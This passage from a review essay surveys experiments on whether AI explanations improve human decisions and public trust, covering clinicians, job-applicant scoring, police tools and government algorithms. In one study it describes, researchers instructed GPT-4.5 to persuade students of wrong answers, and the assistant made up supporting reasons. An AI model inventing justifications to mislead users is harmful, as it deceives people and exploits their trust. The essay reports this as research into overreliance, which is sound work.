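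Even that one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which rises if, for example, the researchers don't describe how they assigned people to groups or if they drop participants afterwards. In the comparison with AI without explanations, the effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. These differences were statistically significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07 and no longer significant (p = 0.06).

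The type of explanation made no significant difference to performance (p = 0.49). The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag concludes that type does not systematically affect performance, but the confidence interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could modestly help or harm.

A small average effect on accuracy could mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations lead them to follow correct and wrong advice more often, by roughly equal amounts. Accuracy would be the same in both cases, but in the second people would be trusting the AI more without good reason. To distinguish the two, researchers need experiments in which they know which advice is wrong.

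### Doctors and explained advice

Medicine has some of the most relevant experiments because the participants are often professionals doing a version of their own job. Rosenbacke (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured the effect of explanations on practising clinicians' trust. Five reported more trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

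One of the ten studies examined whether the trust was deserved. In it, 41 physicians and pharmacists reviewed chemotherapy prescriptions with an AI's recommendations. They were more inclined to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. In earlier interviews by the same team, some clinicians had skipped the explanations, and others had used them only to confirm what they already thought.

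In a randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases and advice from a deliberately biased model. Explanations did not protect the clinicians from the model's bias.

Several newer studies find that the AI's advice matters but the explanation adds little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not significant, and practice might account for some of the improvement because the surgeons completed the three conditions in that order.

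In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for simulated patients. An AI's suggestion strongly influenced the doses, but adding a list of important features did not increase its influence. How useful the doctors found the explanations was also unrelated to whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions. A hospital that surveyed its staff about a new explanation tool could therefore get enthusiastic answers even if the tool had no effect on their decisions.

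In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), clinicians estimated how far along pregnancies were. Explanations did not significantly change how much the clinicians relied on the AI or how much they said they trusted it, but the clinicians became more confident. Those who found the explanations helpful gave more high and more low confidence ratings, which might mean they were using the explanations to tell good estimates from bad ones. The others may have become more confident only because they were doing the task for the third time.

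Other studies report better results for explanations, but their designs can't show whether trust was deserved. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer. Their accuracy rose from 57% unaided to 65% with a model and its SHAP values, but no group saw the model without the SHAP values. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice. This is like reporting the 80 applications in the loan table that the model gets right and omitting the 20 it gets wrong.

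### Explanations of wrong answers

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested the cases that the strep throat study left out. Their 218 participants read six CVs for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, saw an AI's suitability score for each applicant, and gave their own score from 0 to 100. Three of the AI's scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw bars showing how five features, such as work experience and English, affected each AI score.

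The researchers expected the bars to expose the errors. In one case, the bars showed English skills and the final grade counting against an applicant whose CV showed fluent English and an above-average grade. Participants noticed that something was wrong with the low scores, and their own scores differed from the AI's by 27 points on average, compared with 15 points when the AI was accurate. But people who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who did not (p = 0.003). For accurate scores, the explanations made no difference.

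This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating, although the researchers had mentioned the possibility in advance. Participants who saw the bars were worse at correcting the AI but felt that they understood it better, rating their understanding at 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58 without explanations. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) calls this kind of problem the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation creates unwarranted trust, even when the advice is wrong.

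An explanation may persuade people just by being there. Researchers can test this with empty explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain no information. For example, a lender might write that it refused a loan "on the basis of our assessment of your application". Hunsicker and colleagues cite Eiband and colleagues (2019) for the view that merely having an explanation can make people follow a system more and scrutinise it less. Their own result fits this view but doesn't establish it, because none of their participants received an empty explanation. The content of the bars may have persuaded participants by making the low scores look justified.

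### Why people change their minds for the worse

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied how seeing an explanation might lead people to follow bad advice. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw SHAP values. The researchers had tampered with the model's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

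On average, people changed 0.6 wrong answers to right ones and 1.0 right answers to wrong ones, so the AI's advice made their answers slightly less accurate overall.

The researchers then used questionnaires to estimate what led people to make harmful changes. People who found the AI transparent made fewer of them if their other attitudes were the same (an effect of −0.26). But they also tended to think the AI was competent and to hold it responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes (+0.21 and +0.22). The three effects add up to +0.17, so perceived transparency was associated with more harmful changes overall.

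This is a plausible account of how an explanation could both help and harm the same person. A loan officer who sees the reasons for a score may catch an odd one, but may also start to see the decision as the system's responsibility and check it less carefully. The evidence that explanations themselves did harm is much weaker. The correlation of 0.105 between seeing SHAP values and making harmful changes could easily be chance with only 200 people. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the task, so some may have rated the AI as competent because they had followed it.

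### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to distrust an assistant that keeps giving them wrong answers.

In the third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, and then received advice on five of them. On the first four, the advice was always right for some students and always wrong for others. The fifth was a question that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the advice on it was always wrong. Some students discussed each question with GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to be persuasive. Others saw a single sentence stating the supposed answer. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question.

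The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| One sentence, correct answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| One sentence, correct answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

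Students who learned the correct answers adjusted their trust to the assistant's record. Those who didn't were about as likely to believe an assistant that had always been wrong as one that had always been right (the difference between 48% and 38% was not significant). In an earlier experiment without feedback, students were somewhat suspicious of the bad assistant and rated it as being wrong more often than the good one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But on the last question, the bad assistant persuaded 89% of them and the good one persuaded 90%.

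Conversation persuaded 42% of the students overall, while the bare answer persuaded 17%. The assistant had been told to defend an answer, and it made up reasons for it. Unlike SHAP values or counterfactuals, these reasons did not describe how a model had reached a decision. They resemble the lender's false letter about eight months in the present job, and the experiment suggests how well such a letter might work.

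The finding about feedback is worrying for lending, even though most AI systems aren't instructed to deceive their users and students answering quiz questions have little to lose. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### When errors are cheap to spot

Defenders of explanations can reply that many of these experiments used explanations that were hard to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that explanations reduce overreliance when they make the AI's errors easy to spot. If an explanation gives savings of 5 thousand as the main problem with a loan application, and the bank statement on the loan officer's desk shows 25 thousand, the officer can find the mistake in seconds. If the explanation lists the contributions of 40 features,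 checking it could take longer than assessing the application from scratch, and a busy officer will probably accept the AI's advice.

The husky experiment fits this argument, since anyone can see at a glance that an explanation has highlighted snow instead of an animal. So does an X-ray experiment in Rosenbacke's review, in which marks on the images showed doctors where to look and made internal medicine and emergency physicians more accurate (p = 0.042). Radiologists, who presumably knew where to look already, did not improve significantly. However, the benefit came from correct advice, so the experiment shows that explanations can make good advice easier to use, but not that they help people reject bad advice.

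The job applicant example is harder for defenders of explanations to answer. Participants could have checked the bar for English skills with one look at the CV, but the explanations still drew people towards the wrong scores. Perhaps many of them never looked. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that many participants spent little time on the explanations they received. Making explanations easy to check may not be enough if people have no particular reason to check them.

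People also need to know enough to recognise a mistake. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, students felt sure about the opening questions. On the first question, before the assistant had any track record, it persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the final questions, where students were least sure, arguing for the truth gave it no such advantage. Explanations may therefore offer the least protection on the questions where people most need advice.

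### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another proposal is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is meant to get a loan officer, for example, to compare the AI's assessment of an application with their own instead of looking for reasons to agree with it.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier experiments that favour having people decide before they see an AI's advice. In one, veterinary radiologists who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI. In another, deciding first improved the performance of people working with an AI. In the third, by Buçinca and colleagues, it reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although people also reported less trust in the system. Only the third result directly concerns the acceptance of wrong advice. The radiologists may have rejected good advice, and the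 better performance in the second experiment could have come from following a superior AI more often.

Spillner and colleagues then ran their own test, in which 298 people predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for four students. About half the participants decided before seeing its prediction, and about half received an explanation that highlighted three features of each case.

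Deciding before seeing the AI's prediction increased overreliance, raising the odds that people accepted a wrong prediction by about 58%. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. The researchers suggest that people who had already thought hard about a case were more open to a second opinion.

Explanations did affect what people said about their trust, but the effect depended on the order of events.

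| Average reported trust (1 to 5) | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's prediction immediately | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Decided first | 3.20 | 3.34 |

A researcher who tested only the second arrangement might report that explanations build trust and miss that participants were no better at rejecting wrong predictions. Participants' reported trust also correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often they agreed with the AI.

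This experiment shows that deciding first can't be relied on to work everywhere. It doesn't overturn the earlier evidence for the method, because it included only four wrong predictions and the consequences were imaginary. But in the study by Matschak and colleagues, people pricing cars also committed to an answer first and still made more harmful changes than helpful ones.

A more promising design tells people when to trust the AI instead of giving reasons for its answer. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimated how likely the person and the AI each were to be right in each case. It tested three ways of using these estimates: showing them to the person, adapting the order of work to them, and adapting the AI's recommendation to them. All three improved people's decisions, mainly by reducing overtrust, without making people reject good advice. Ghassemi thinks doctors need something similar,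 a warning when the model is likely to be wrong.

A bank could build such estimates for its loan officers, who make the same kind of decision every day, if it eventually learned which decisions were right. A refused applicant sees only one decision and has no record to compare it with, so the bank could not build them for that person.

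## Do explanations raise the public's trust?

Participants in user experiments use an AI system, and many are shown its explanations. Most of the public does not use the system or see its explanations. A bank sends its reasons only to the applicants it refuses, so everyone else must judge the bank's AI from news reports, other people's stories and their existing opinions of banks.

People also judge the organisation that uses the software. Nieuwenhuizen (2025) argues in *Trust and transparency in algorithmic governance* that research on particular algorithms misses this wider setting. Suppose a police force accurately explains why an algorithm sent extra patrols to a street. A resident who thinks the force has picked on the neighbourhood for years may believe the explanation and still trust the police no more than before. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased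 system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, found that no form of explanation helped lay people or retired police officers reach an appropriate level of trust.

### A police tool for reporting online fraud

The Dutch police have an online tool for people who think a web shop or seller has cheated them. It uses algorithms to assess each case and recommends whether to file a report. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) describes two experiments in which representative samples of citizens used a mock version of the tool.

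All participants in the first experiment (n = 717) received the same recommendation. Some also received an explanation of the algorithm's procedure, a rationale for this particular recommendation, or both. Any of these raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier summary of the experiments, called the increase "major" and reported little variation between types of explanation. The second experiment (n = 1,005) added instructions for getting the result the person wanted, much like recourse, which had a "limited but real" effect on trust.

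The type of explanation may matter more than this suggests. According to Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, giving reasons for the specific decision had a substantial effect on trust, while procedural information had only a small effect. The police therefore asked Nieuwenhuizen to rewrite the messages that advise people not to file a report. Each message now gives a specific reason, for example that the police list the web shop as trustworthy or that the person hasn't waited long enough for a delivery to count as missing.

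With the old messages, 72% of people whom the tool advised not to file a report filed one anyway. In the experiment, the figure was 9.4% among people who received specific reasons. The difference does not measure the effect of the explanations, because the first group thought they had really lost money and the second were using a mock tool.

The experiments also can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Everybody received the same recommendation, so the experiments couldn't compare responses to good and bad advice. If the police wrongly listed a fraudulent shop as trustworthy, a convincing message could persuade a victim to drop a valid complaint.

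### Effort or content?

The 2025 paper on the police tool suggests that people may trust recommendations more when they see the government making an effort to explain them, whatever the explanation contains. *AI algorithm transparency pipelines for trust not prisms* similarly interprets transparency as a signal that an organisation is accountable.

This could help account for how explanations might influence people who never read them, since knowing that an agency provides them may be enough. But it would also mean that an agency could earn as much trust with an unfaithful explanation as with a faithful one. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) gives some reason for concern, because participants considered explanations of an algorithm's purpose fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means.

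The police experiments can't separate effort from content, because every explanation involved both. An experiment at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods comes closer to separating them, because one of its explanations was empty. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, recruited 4,250 people to match the German population in age, gender and education. Participants read official letters about a child's daycare place, a university application and an asylum seeker's request to move nearer his sister. Some letters carried an official's signature, and others said the decision was fully automated.

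The table shows how much each type of reason raised perceived fairness, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with a letter that gave no reason. The examples are from the daycare letter.

| Reason | What the letter said | Automated decision | Official's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The authority followed the applicable regulations | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | +0.48 | +0.34 |
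| Counterfactual | The rule, and that the mother could have got an offer by considering centres further away | +1.10 | +0.74 |
| Causal | The rule, and that the chosen centres had no places | +1.22 | +0.82 |

The empty reason raised perceived fairness about a quarter as much as the causal one for automated decisions, and almost half as much for officials' decisions. So appearing to give a reason has some effect, but people seem to care much more about what the reason says when a machine decides. These results concern fairness, though, and people may consider a decision fair without trusting the system that made it. A stock phrase about regulations also shows very little effort, so the comparison may understate how much a visible effort to explain could help.

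In *From Explaining to Engaging*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2025) tested whether interactive explanations affect how fair people think an AI system is and how willing they are to adopt it. The 562 participants considered the system's decision in a child welfare case. Some read a fixed explanation, some could reorder the factors in it, and some could ask questions. The interactive versions made no significant difference to either outcome. The content of the explanation and people's existing attitudes to AI mattered more.

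Henning and Langenbach found no significant overall difference between causal and counterfactual reasons. In the daycare case, however, people rated the causal reason as fairer, whether an official or a machine had made the decision. Perhaps the counterfactual seemed to blame the mother for choosing the wrong centres. As in the drink-driving experiment, the reasons were example sentences, so the study didn't test the methods that might produce them.

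### Knowing that an explanation exists

The University of Tokyo's *Explainable AI for Government* describes two experiments by Aoki and colleagues, published in 2024. In one, a ministry's algorithm rejected a company's grant application. In the other, a tax authority's algorithm selected a company for an inspection. Participants either learned that there was no explanation or read a general description of one of four types, but none received an actual explanation. Two of the types were counterfactual explanation and feature attribution, which the researchers call "input-based". The others were group-based explanation, which shows how outcomes differed between groups in the training data, and case-based explanation, which presents the most similar past cases.

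In both experiments, some types of explanation made people see the decision as more accurate and trustworthy. They made the grant decision seem fairer, but not the tax inspection decision. The detailed results also differed between the two experiments, and Aoki and colleagues say they are not robust. The results may have differed because people want different things from an explanation in the two cases. A company that has lost a grant may want to know how to win the next one, while a company facing an inspection may want to know whether the tax authority has singled it out.

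The 1,200 participants were senior officers of Japanese companies, who may react differently from the general public. But the officers read a description of an explanation, much as most citizens might hear that an authority explains its decisions and never see an example.

Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, surveyed nationally representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy. Each person considered six AI and algorithmic systems, one each from finance, health, public services, employment, online shopping and digital media. Everyone read a neutral description of the systems, and the researchers tested the effect of adding a non-technical explanation of how the systems worked. These explanations were global, so they did not justify individual decisions.

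The explanations made people more willing to delegate decisions to the systems, an effect Boulu-Reshef and Louafi call "measurable, though modest". Most of the increase was linked to more favourable attitudes to the systems, and less of it to changed beliefs about them. This fits the idea that explanations can win people over without teaching them much. However, a favourable attitude and a willingness to delegate are so similar that it is hard to say whether one caused the other.

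Privacy concerns persisted. This isn't surprising, because explaining how a lender uses information about people's savings doesn't reassure someone who objects to the lender having it.

### Explanations compared with other safeguards

A government could also try to earn trust by keeping officials in charge, hearing people's objections or making its systems more accurate. In the Max Planck experiment, people rated officials' decisions about 0.58 points fairer than automated ones when both came without a reason. With a causal or counterfactual reason, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. An automated decision with a causal reason scored about 0.6 points higher than an official's decision without one, so for these participants a causal reason made up for not having an official decide.

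Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. The difference shrank if the AI judge's decisions were easier to interpret, and also if the parties got a hearing.

Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, compared more safeguards at once. They showed 1,213 US adults five proposals each for using an algorithm in a government programme. Nine features of each proposal varied at random. One proposal might include explanations but no hearings, for example, and another might include hearings and a more accurate algorithm. The effect of explanations is then

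share of proposals accepted with explanations − share accepted without them,

averaged over all the random combinations of the other features. If people accepted 60% of the proposals with explanations and 52% of those without, the effect would be 8 percentage points.

Explanations, advance notice, hearings and human involvement all made proposals more acceptable. Haim and Yogev describe these as features that treat people as individuals and give them more of a say. EU data protection law already combines explanation with human intervention and a right to contest some automated decisions. But the policy area in which the government wanted to use the algorithm had the largest effect on whether people found a proposal fair and acceptable. Accuracy had the largest effect on whether they thought it efficient.

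In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, more than 3,000 people from representative German samples chose between algorithms for policing and healthcare. They were willing to accept less transparency, and less involvement of affected people in designing the algorithm, for small gains in effectiveness.

Transparency about a system is different from an explanation of one's own case, so the American and German results may not conflict. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* used the examples of a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, and found that explaining the decision raised trust more than making the algorithm accessible. The effect extended beyond trust in the algorithm. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in China in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* and again found that explanations raised trust. They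 also found that access to the algorithm mattered, and that transparency had more effect when decisions left more room for judgement.

People may therefore want a reason if an algorithm refuses them a visa, but care less about transparency in a hospital's algorithm if a less transparent one is slightly more effective. None of these studies tested that directly.

### Learning about the risks

More information doesn't always raise trust. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked about 1,200 people in the UK to read descriptions of how the government handles taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some descriptions had officials doing the work. Others had AI doing it and emphasised the benefits, and a third set added one of three risks:

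- People can't assess how the AI reaches its decisions.
- People can't effectively contest its decisions.
- The government comes to depend on the AI and loses the staff and skills to do without it.

Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also increased people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 7. When the description also included a risk, trust fell below its level for officials. The sense of losing control rose from 4.14 for officials to between 5.36 and 5.43, depending on the risk. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

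An explanation could help with the first risk, but the other two require a way to appeal against decisions and a government that keeps enough skilled staff. All three risks reduced trust by similar amounts, so even perfect explanations would leave people with two serious reasons for distrust. Wuttke and colleagues didn't test whether an explanation would restore any of the lost trust.

Their measure was also very sensitive to what people had just read. One of its two questions asked whether the government can be trusted to always act in citizens' best interests. A short description of tax administration probably didn't change anyone's settled view on that, so the effects may fade quickly. But a government that deploys AI widely can expect people to hear about the risks repeatedly.

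### Who makes the rules

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed people in its member countries in 2025 about their governments' use of AI. Its *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports how many were confident that government agencies would achieve each of six outcomes.

| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to people's needs | 43% |
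| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where they use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

On average, 35% of people weren't confident about any of the six. Up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, so many people may not have a firm opinion yet. People who felt they could explain AI were more optimistic than those with only a general idea of it. But they also tend to be younger and better educated, so this doesn't show that explaining AI to the public would make people more optimistic.

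The OECD also looked at which views of government were associated with optimism about its use of AI. Confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately had by far the strongest association. This fits Knowles and Richards's argument that the public judges AI by whether there seem to be rules and somebody to enforce them. The OECD's finding is only a correlation, and people who think well of their government may give favourable answers to every question. The analysis adjusted for trust in the national government and civil service, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

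People who have never seen an explanation of an AI system can still hear about a scandal involving one. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a system used by the tax authorities led to false fraud accusations against 26,000 families, and its algorithm disproportionately targeted people with dual nationality or a migrant background. Publishing an accurate explanation of the algorithm early enough might have lowered trust in the system but spared many of the families.

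This suggests that explanations could earn public trust indirectly, through the journalists, regulators and campaigners who examine them. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government* summarises Nieuwenhuizen's finding that organisations often improve their algorithms when they have to disclose how they use them. The improved algorithms may then earn more trust, even from people who don't know about the disclosures.

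Public registers that disclose which algorithms governments use have had limited success so far. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, found that organisations disclose information selectively and that watchdogs and oversight authorities don't find the registers useful. The registers may still make organisations more careful, and Nieuwenhuizen calls them "a meaningful box-ticking exercise".

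### Evidence from real use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys and imaginary cases. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) is an exception. It describes a randomised trial with clients of a leading French robo-advisor, an online service whose algorithm recommends investments. Some clients saw charts of the factors behind their recommended level of risk, similar to a feature attribution, while others saw the usual website.

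The charts did not make clients more likely to accept the recommendation or to engage with the service. First-time clients were more likely to accept it than returning clients, and phone users more likely than computer users, whether or not they saw an explanation. The trial measured reliance among people who had already chosen to use a robo-advisor, so it doesn't show how the charts would affect the wider public's trust. But it shows that the gains in trust people report in surveys may not carry over to decisions about their own money.

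Human involvement did better in another field experiment, described in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025). Customers of a large European savings bank received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker who had the final say. They were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, and the advice was no worse. The experiment didn't compare the banker with an explanation, so it doesn't show which would be the better use of a bank's money.

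No published study seems to have measured public trust before and after an organisation introduced feature attributions, counterfactuals or causal explanations. Such a study could introduce explanations in some regions before others and survey residents of all of them for several years, including people who had never dealt with the system. The rewritten messages in the Dutch police tool were a chance to at least measure the effect on real users. Utrecht University expected results within months of the change, but the 2025 paper on the tool is about the two experiments with the mock version.
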